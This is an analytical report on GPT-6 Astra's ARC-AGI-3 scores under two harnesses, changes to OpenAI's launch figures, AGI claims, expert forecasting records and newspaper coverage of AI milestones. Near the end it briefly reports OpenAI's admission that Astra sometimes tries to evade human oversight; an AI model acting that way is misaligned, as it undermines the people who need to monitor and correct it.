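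The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, where Sol did worse than on the public ones under the same harness, so the comparison doesn't show that Sol was better.

OpenAI's complaint about the harness was reasonable, because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago and Sol could not. The best defence of the plain interface is that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what is worth writing down. Chollet replied that he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that any customer could use. He granted that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings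 and the cost.

ARC Prize then added a second official condition. Its testing policy now describes two:

- **The Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. It preserves the notes that the model chooses to write.
- **The Provider Adapter harness** uses the memory features that a model's own developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

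ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal help, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model can do when it runs as its developer intended. Someone choosing between companies might care more about the Standard score, and someone who wants to know what a product can do should probably look at the Provider Adapter score.

### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

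ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and published all twelve scores and costs on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousands) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
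| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to scores, and even with it set to "none", Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. With the Standard harness, more effort usually raised scores a lot, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must redo it every turn. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Its policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, but every run in the table exceeded that limit.

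OpenAI's launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol. A footnote says that Astra ran with two changed settings. A reader would have to know already that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The closest fair comparisons look like this:

| Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Private reasoning kept, with compaction | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

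Astra gained 55 points in the first row and 62 in the second. The second comparison is rougher because the games differ, and ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but harder in its testing policy. Sol did better on the public games with the official harness, so the gap in the second row would probably have been wider on identical games.

The jump was therefore large with either harness. The two models' scores, 7.8% and 99.9%, are 92 points apart, and the gap is still 55 points when both use the Standard harness. The Next Web's headline went too far in crediting OpenAI's number to the harness and "not the model", as its own article more or less concedes. But the headline is right that a harness can add a lot. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

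With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In ARC Prize's experience, once a frontier model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Astra's wide margin suggests it would also have done well against the old second-best baseline, though probably on fewer levels.

The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, much more than the roughly $13 per attempt that ARC Prize paid its human testers.

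ARC Prize also watched how Astra played. Astra wrote itself notes in a compressed code it had invented, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and what to do next. In a separate trial, with a harness that let it write and run programs, it built tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and for moving guards. These records are better evidence of learning than the score because they show the model forming a theory of an unfamiliar game and then using it.

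### The figures that OpenAI altered

OpenAI's launch post changed several times in its first two days. The company published it shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back more than an hour later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changes on five benchmarks. OpenAI gave Forlini's magazine, Fortune, two explanations for the withdrawal, then said that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

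| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on Astra's standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's hallucination test (lower is better) | Astra 4.2% to 2%, Sol 12.2% to 9.4%; both later restored | Better |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78%, then 83%; Sol 83% to 80.5%, then 83% | Better |
| A coding test | Astra 57.7% to 57.9% | Slightly better |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a hacking test | Sol 5.5% to 11.5% | Worse |
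| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1%, Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4% | Worse |

Three of the changes made Astra look better and two did not, which is weak evidence of a deliberate pattern. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal because the model and its settings are still shifting in the last days before a launch.

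Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell by almost ten points. Most of the scores in OpenAI's table fit a test of 41 questions, and on a test that short the drop would be only four questions, which could be the ordinary noise that OpenAI mentioned. The bigger problem is that readers could not tell what OpenAI had changed or why. By 5 September the post again gave Fable 5.1's score as 87.8%, and it listed Sol at 5.5% on ExploitBench.

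The ARC-AGI-3 figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to reporters to 99.9% in the published post. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results with the Provider Adapter, 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI says in the post that it reports the best score at any effort, so it probably replaced the max-effort score with the higher one. ARC Prize ran its own tests, so none of the other changes casts doubt on its scores.

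### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He had been more careful a little earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told reporters that in a couple of years people might look back and date AGI to about this model. He also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of its scale, which was true with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

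ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. This position is awkward because, when ARC Prize published its data on human players in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers could fairly have taken this to mean that a model which matched those players would be AGI. Strictly, though, failing a test can rule out general intelligence even if passing can't establish it. Chollet said much the same in 2024 about the first ARC test. ARC Prize also believes that an AGI should solve the games under the Standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

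Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. He said he was confident someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. One describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools or memory. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% illustrates her last question.

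On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's hedges. TechSpot reported that it was his second such announcement of the year. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*) and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

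Huang had a financial interest in claiming that AGI has arrived. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips it used to train Astra. An interest that large is a reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't make the claim false. Huang's failure to define AGI is a more serious fault, because nobody can check whether he is right without a definition.

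Forrester, a research firm, agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but it also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It said Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI and then turned to the ten requirements in one of his bets, several of which look more like superintelligence. People can check this charge because both the definition and the terms of the bet are in writing.

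## Whether experts changed their forecasts

When a forecast includes a date and a probability, anyone can check later whether the forecaster changed their mind. Forecasters who doubt a test result should change their forecasts less than those who trust it, so a small change isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

### How much doubt should weaken an update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will match people at most office work within ten years. An AI then passes a landmark test, and the forecaster judges that a pass was four times as likely if this prediction is true as if it is false. Using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, the forecaster multiplies the odds by four. Odds of 1 to 4 become even odds, so the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

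A critic then reports that the model may have seen the questions in training. The forecaster now thinks there is an even chance that the score is an artefact, meaning that it came from a fault in the test and has no bearing on the hypothesis. Belief should be 20% if the score is an artefact and 50% if it is sound, and the average of the two is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%.

If the forecaster were 90% sure that the score was an artefact, their belief in the hypothesis would rise only from 20% to 23%. It shouldn't fall below 20%, because debunking a result removes a reason to believe the hypothesis without giving a reason to disbelieve it. The forecaster would need another argument to go lower, such as that a company with a better model would have had no need to exaggerate.

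In this example, the result raises the forecast by 30 percentage points and the criticism lowers it by 15. A researcher would have to question the forecaster before the result, after it, and after the criticism to observe both changes. Asking only at the beginning and the end would show a rise from 20% to 35%. A forecaster who had never heard of the criticism would give the same two answers after judging the pass to be only about 2.2 times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false.

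### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It surveys researchers on when they expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About one in five of those contacted took part, answering between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 7 to 15 weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended.

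Because a program had already beaten a top Go player, the survey asked when an AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. The median forecast from the 42 researchers who answered was 17.6 years, or roughly the beginning of 2034. Median forecasts were much shorter for games that machines had not yet won, at 3.6 years for the World Series of Poker and 6 years for StarCraft.

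The new Go milestone turned an objection to AlphaGo, that it needed far more practice than a person, into a forecasting question. Learning from few examples is a real ability that the match hadn't tested, and asking about it didn't imply that AlphaGo hadn't won, though some people would call it moving the goalposts. The organisers chose the wording, so it isn't evidence that researchers had changed their minds. Their answers can't show whether the match changed their beliefs either, because nobody had asked them the same questions before March 2016.

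The later surveys do allow comparisons over time. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, which put the 50% date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the year before. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

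OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and news of GPT-4's bar exam score spread widely. Martínez's recalculation came out later, five months before the 2023 survey. If the score shortened researchers' timelines and the correction lengthened them again, the 2023 survey results reflect only the net effect, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened that year. Many researchers had also been using the models themselves, which was probably a better guide to their abilities than any exam.

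The surveys didn't follow the same people, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 study that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Between the two surveys, AlphaGo Master won 60 straight games and beat Ke Jie. The date by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that this could easily be chance. The 2019 team had also reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts pointed out in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Still, there is no sign that three more years of victories at games led these researchers to expect HLMI sooner.

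Wording greatly affects such dates. In 2016 some researchers got a question about the "full automation of labor" instead of the one about HLMI. The two are logically similar, yet the 50% date was 122 years away for full automation and 45 for HLMI. In a regression by Grace and colleagues, people asked to name a year for a given probability expected HLMI about 29% sooner than people asked to give a probability for a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that researchers optimistic about AI may be more likely to respond. Because AI Impacts has kept its main questions nearly the same, the change from one survey to the next is more informative than any of the dates.

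Survey forecasts also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning the answers into a single date takes two steps, fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, both of which require judgement. Forecasts about Atari games show how much the method can matter. Grace and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents expected an AI to beat professional testers at every Atari game in 8.8 years, or by early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* combined the 2016 forecasts by another method and got late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the milestone in March 2020, so the forecast was about 5 years too late by the first method and 13 by the second.

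The 2016 respondents expected about four of the survey's milestones to be reached by January 2022, but only two were, so they were less cautious than they may appear. People can cite an early milestone as an example of underestimation as soon as it is reached, but they easily overlook a late one because it hasn't happened yet. Anyone who judges forecasters by famous AI successes will therefore tend to find that they expected progress to be too slow.

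### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. Three of the AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The other was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students.

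| Outcome | Chance given by specialists | Chance given by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Language models improved faster than people expected, which would raise scores on all four tests, so the forecasters' four mistakes were not separate. But the forecasters greatly overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity.

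Across the 38 questions settled so far, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Participants' short-term accuracy also had no clear link to their beliefs about long-term risk. Those who had been right about MATH were no more or less likely than others to worry about human extinction.

The tournament partly tested persuasion, because participants exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. The two sides barely converged, but they were arguing about long-term dangers rather than whether a particular test result was sound. The low odds in the table show what people believed before the results, so we can't use the tournament to measure how much they changed their forecasts afterwards.

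### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute later set up a panel to track people's forecasts over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

The panel (LEAP) has twice asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9.

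The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

Experts among the 74% could still have changed their minds a good deal after a year of remarkable results, because one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. The outcomes experts considered most likely give a better idea of how much their views moved. The share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

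A forecaster can also be surprised by test scores and still expect society to change slowly. Some scores clearly surprised LEAP's experts. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

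A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which the earlier models hadn't solved. The experts' 2030 forecast had still come true about five years early, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest. An objection like this should make forecasters update less, as in the worked example. LEAP hadn't asked its panel to read the objection and forecast again.

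The 2026 repeat of the impact question closed almost four months before GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out, so it can't show how the panel reacted to Astra or to the argument about the harness.

### Whether almost everyone was too slow

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

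Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, found by its AI agents. LEAP's median expert had come much closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance by 2040, though that question was easier because it also counted solutions that AI had "substantially" helped with. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

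Todd also missed on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. In 2025 he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He says he erred because he guessed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall back partway to its old rate. He had also treated benchmark gains as steps of equal size, when a rise from 2% to 4% may take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. These mistakes about trends have little to do with whether any single score was genuine.

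Todd's "almost everyone" is probably too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose respondents were mostly right about benchmarks for AI research. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, summarising what seems to be the same survey, adds that respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

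Whether forecasts look hyped or cautious can depend on which ones are collected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four had failed because they overestimated AI, including claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete. Todd's method of collecting median survey answers, which shows caution instead, is the better guide to what experts as a group believed, because nobody picked those answers for being striking.

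### Forecasts that depend on disputed tests

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI are partly forecasts about how a dispute will end. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, defined as a single system that can pass four tests. It must resolve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. It must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university admissions test), learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize.

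*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike an exam paper, an interrogator adapts to the candidate and looks for weaknesses. That seems right for skilled interrogators, but most interrogators in the persona experiments just made small talk.

The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, but in 2021 Metaculus opened a question on when an AI would win the prize's silver medal. Five people answered, with a median forecast of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. It had closed by December 2024 and was awaiting resolution, so they could not update their forecasts there after GPT-4.5's pass in March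 2025.

Forecasters who predict a date for Metaculus's "weakly general" AI question have to guess what AI will be able to do, whether anyone will stage a suitable Turing test, and whether Metaculus will accept it. If the predicted date moves later, they may have become more doubtful about AI, or they may have noticed that nobody is running the test.

Other organisers leave the decision to people's judgement. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. LEAP asks when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, which the median expert expects in 2050 if it happens this century. Under LEAP's detailed definition, the system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least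 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Members could still disagree about whether a particular system meets that standard, just as Brockman and Knoop disagreed about Astra.

Using a panel or a named judge avoids the problem of a cancelled contest, but forecasters then have to predict opinions as well as technology. Someone might be sure that AI will pass every test by 2035 and still expect most of the panel to keep saying no until 2050.

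### The bet on Olympiad gold

The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, had long argued about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose the Mathematical Olympiad. The market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the prediction site Manifold, quotes their forecasts. In February 2022, Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in a contest. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

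Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal was unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally would, after a gold, find Yudkowsky's view twice as credible as Christiano's, or 67% to 33%. That is a modest gain for Yudkowsky, and it leaves most of their disagreement unresolved.

Much of the discussion on the market page is about the bet's conditions. An existing challenge required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky called such rules foolish real-world obstacles and bet only that the ability would exist. The market would resolve to "yes" if either he or Christiano acknowledged a success. Traders then argued over whether a model could qualify in early 2025 by taking the 2024 Olympiad exam. One thought it should count if the developer confirmed that the model hadn't seen the questions. Another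 replied that the bet required an AI built before the contest it entered. Christiano ended the argument by saying that only the 2025 Olympiad would count, and only for a system built before it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI announced first and chose its own graders, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers. People could dispute OpenAI's medal without affecting the forecast that an AI would win gold, because one sound result was enough. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as correct based on DeepMind's 35 points out of 42, and the Forecasting Research Institute also treats gold as achieved in July 2025. Manifold resolved its market on 9 December.

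Traders had changed their forecasts months before AI systems won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the argument about the 2024 paper, one trader bought shares at a price that implied an 82% chance of gold. DeepMind had reached silver-medal level in 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning models were improving quickly. From 82%, the July announcement could raise the forecast by at most 18 percentage points, so a poll taken just before and after it would have made the gold look much less important than the earlier results.

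### Individual forecasters

The people whose views would be most interesting often give no forecast to track. Chollet's comments on o3 in December 2024, for instance, included no date or probability for AGI, so they can't show how far his timeline moved. His guess about o3's score on ARC-AGI-2 was right, but it concerned only one model on one test.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts under similar definitions of AGI. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. The chart includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but not Chollet.

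Most of the forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and the beginning of 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who published an update between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The chart groups the forecasts into four periods, so it doesn't show the week in which a forecast changed. But GPT-4.5's Turing test pass and the Olympiad golds both came in 2025. If those results made these forecasters expect AGI sooner, other news that year outweighed them.

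Kokotajlo and Lifland also publish their reasons, which makes their record unusually useful. Their "automated coder" milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

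Their main evidence was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of human expert work. METR had revised its measurements, newer models were continuing the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He lowered his standard after seeing what a machine could do, which is the opposite of the AI effect.

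Their group made a larger change on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had earlier put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores had come out two months before the update, but the group attributed the change to METR's estimate.

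METR's measurements are also open to dispute. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the time-horizon trend "has its flaws", though they consider it the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. They adjust their forecasts in response to a measure they have examined closely, and seem to give less weight to the landmark tests in the news. However, they are a handful of specialists, and other experts may be more easily impressed.

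### What happened between the forecasts

None of these records isolates the effect of a dispute. The intervals between forecasts were so long that each contained a disputed result, the criticism of it and a lot of other news.

| Record | Forecasts compared | A dispute in the interval | Other news in the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts surveys | Summer 2022 and October 2023 | GPT-4's bar exam percentile and Martínez's correction | The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
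| LEAP's question on AI's impact | Summer 2025 and spring 2026 | Whether training on similar puzzles had raised ARC-AGI-2 scores | Rapid growth in the use of coding agents |
| Kokotajlo's forecasts | August and November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

The nine weeks between GPT-4's bar exam score and Martínez's recalculation offered the best opportunity to measure whether experts changed their forecasts. A panel that answered the same question every month could have given forecasts before the score, during those nine weeks and after the recalculation, but LEAP didn't start until two years later. Even a monthly panel would have been too slow to separate reactions to Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which came out on the same day.

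## How newspapers and news sites reported the milestones

Most people learn about landmark AI tests from the news, not from ARC Prize's results tables or Deep Blue's logs, so journalists strongly influence which score people hear and whether they learn that anyone doubts it. Researchers have studied this coverage mainly through content analysis, in which they code samples of articles by fixed rules.

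### Three decades of the New York Times

The longest record comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales. The workers also marked which of eight hopes, such as better healthcare, and seven concerns, such as losing control of AI, appeared in it.

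The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. One vote out of three was enough to record a hope or concern. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one in five were false alarms. Requiring two votes would have removed the false alarms but missed 41% of the real cases.

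Coverage of AI fell after 1987 to its lowest level in 1995, then rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last few years of the study.

Neither Deep Blue's win over Kasparov nor AlphaGo's over Lee Sedol accounts for these trends. Chess was among the keywords most closely tied to AI in 1995–99, so the newspaper clearly connected Deep Blue with the subject. But Fast and Horvitz report a turning point in 2009, twelve years after Kasparov lost. Their study provides little evidence about AlphaGo, because the articles end about two months after the Lee Sedol match and the keyword comparison ends in 2015.

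Fast and Horvitz's method could have hidden a short-lived effect in 1997. They counted articles by year, which dilutes a burst of a few weeks, and their search would have missed any match report that called Deep Blue a computer and never mentioned AI. The data on fear are also thin. Coders found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or seven or eight a year, so a handful of articles could noticeably shift the trend line.

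Fast and Horvitz quote two articles about people's warnings to illustrate the growing fears. In the 2009 article, computer scientists debate whether to limit their own research. The 2015 article explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. Two examples don't prove much, but they show that fear could enter the coverage without a machine passing a famous test.

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) covered the years around AlphaGo more fully, coding the topics, frames, risks and benefits of AI in five major newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business was one of the dominant topics, so reports of matches and exams competed for space with a lot of ordinary company news. In Singapore, a manual analysis of 336 articles on conversational AI from three major news websites found that they tended to focus on benefits and advances.

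### Deep Blue as a rival, AlphaGo as a partner

*Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares how newspapers, specialist magazines, biographies, live broadcasts and documentaries presented the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches. IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humanity. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent and unlike a human, and its match as fruitful cooperation. Bory argues that companies use such stories to promote what is new about their products.

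Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes a well-known column by the American writer Charles Krauthammer, who wrote of "the terrors to come" after the second game between Deep Blue and Kasparov in 1997. He was alarmed because the machine had "played like a human". The same game made Kasparov suspect that a human had helped it. Krauthammer's fear depended on believing that the machine had played alone, which suggests that doubts about a result can make it less frightening.

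Minocher thinks Bory's contrast is too simple. AlphaGo also depended on a lot of hardware, DeepMind didn't give players access to it, and people saw both human and inhuman qualities in its play. Much of the coverage still presented the Lee match as man against machine.

One press study that Minocher cites compared Chinese and American news coverage of AlphaGo. Through counting and close reading, the researchers found that the Chinese press was more likely to frame the program as non-threatening. They attributed this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go.

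That explanation is plausible, but journalists in the two countries also work differently. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai, notes that American reporters investigate AI's discriminatory effects and follow major lawsuits against technology companies, while Chinese media seldom follow such cases closely before an official decision. AlphaGo may have looked harmless in Chinese newspapers partly because they were less critical of new technology in general. Comparing American and Chinese coverage of a milestone unrelated to Go would help separate the two explanations.

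"Non-threatening" can also mean different things. A newspaper can present a program as no danger to humanity while its readers worry that their country is falling behind, which is the threat Kai-Fu Lee's remark about a "Sputnik moment" referred to.

### How a test condition dropped out of the news

None of these studies followed a single caveat from its source into the news. The reports on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 make this possible because the model had two official ARC-AGI-3 scores, both public from the first day.

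OpenAI had explained in July that two harness settings nearly tripled its older model's score on the public games. Yet in the opening paragraph of its launch post, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and left the test conditions to a footnote. ARC Prize put both scores in the first sentence of its summary and in a post on X. The post had 293,000 views in the copy that Marcus reproduced that day.

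The Next Web's launch story set the 99.9% beside the older model's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. A day later, The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (2026) reported that Astra had reached "human parity" on the test. The article was otherwise skeptical. It pointed out that OpenAI was planning to list its shares and stood to gain from declaring the AGI era, and it dwelt on the company's admission that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

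The article presented the score as trustworthy mainly because ARC Prize had run the test. ARC Prize did run it, but an independent tester can still use the developer's preferred settings. The article quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". The quotation didn't mention that his figure came from the run with OpenAI's settings. The company's opening paragraph also left this out, so a sceptical reporter could easily have overlooked it.

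The Next Web was unusually candid on 6 September, when it published both scores and admitted that its launch story had left out the difference. It added that its follow-up had described human parity "on the same basis". But the follow-up doesn't appear to carry a correction notice, so someone who finds it through a search may never learn about the second score.

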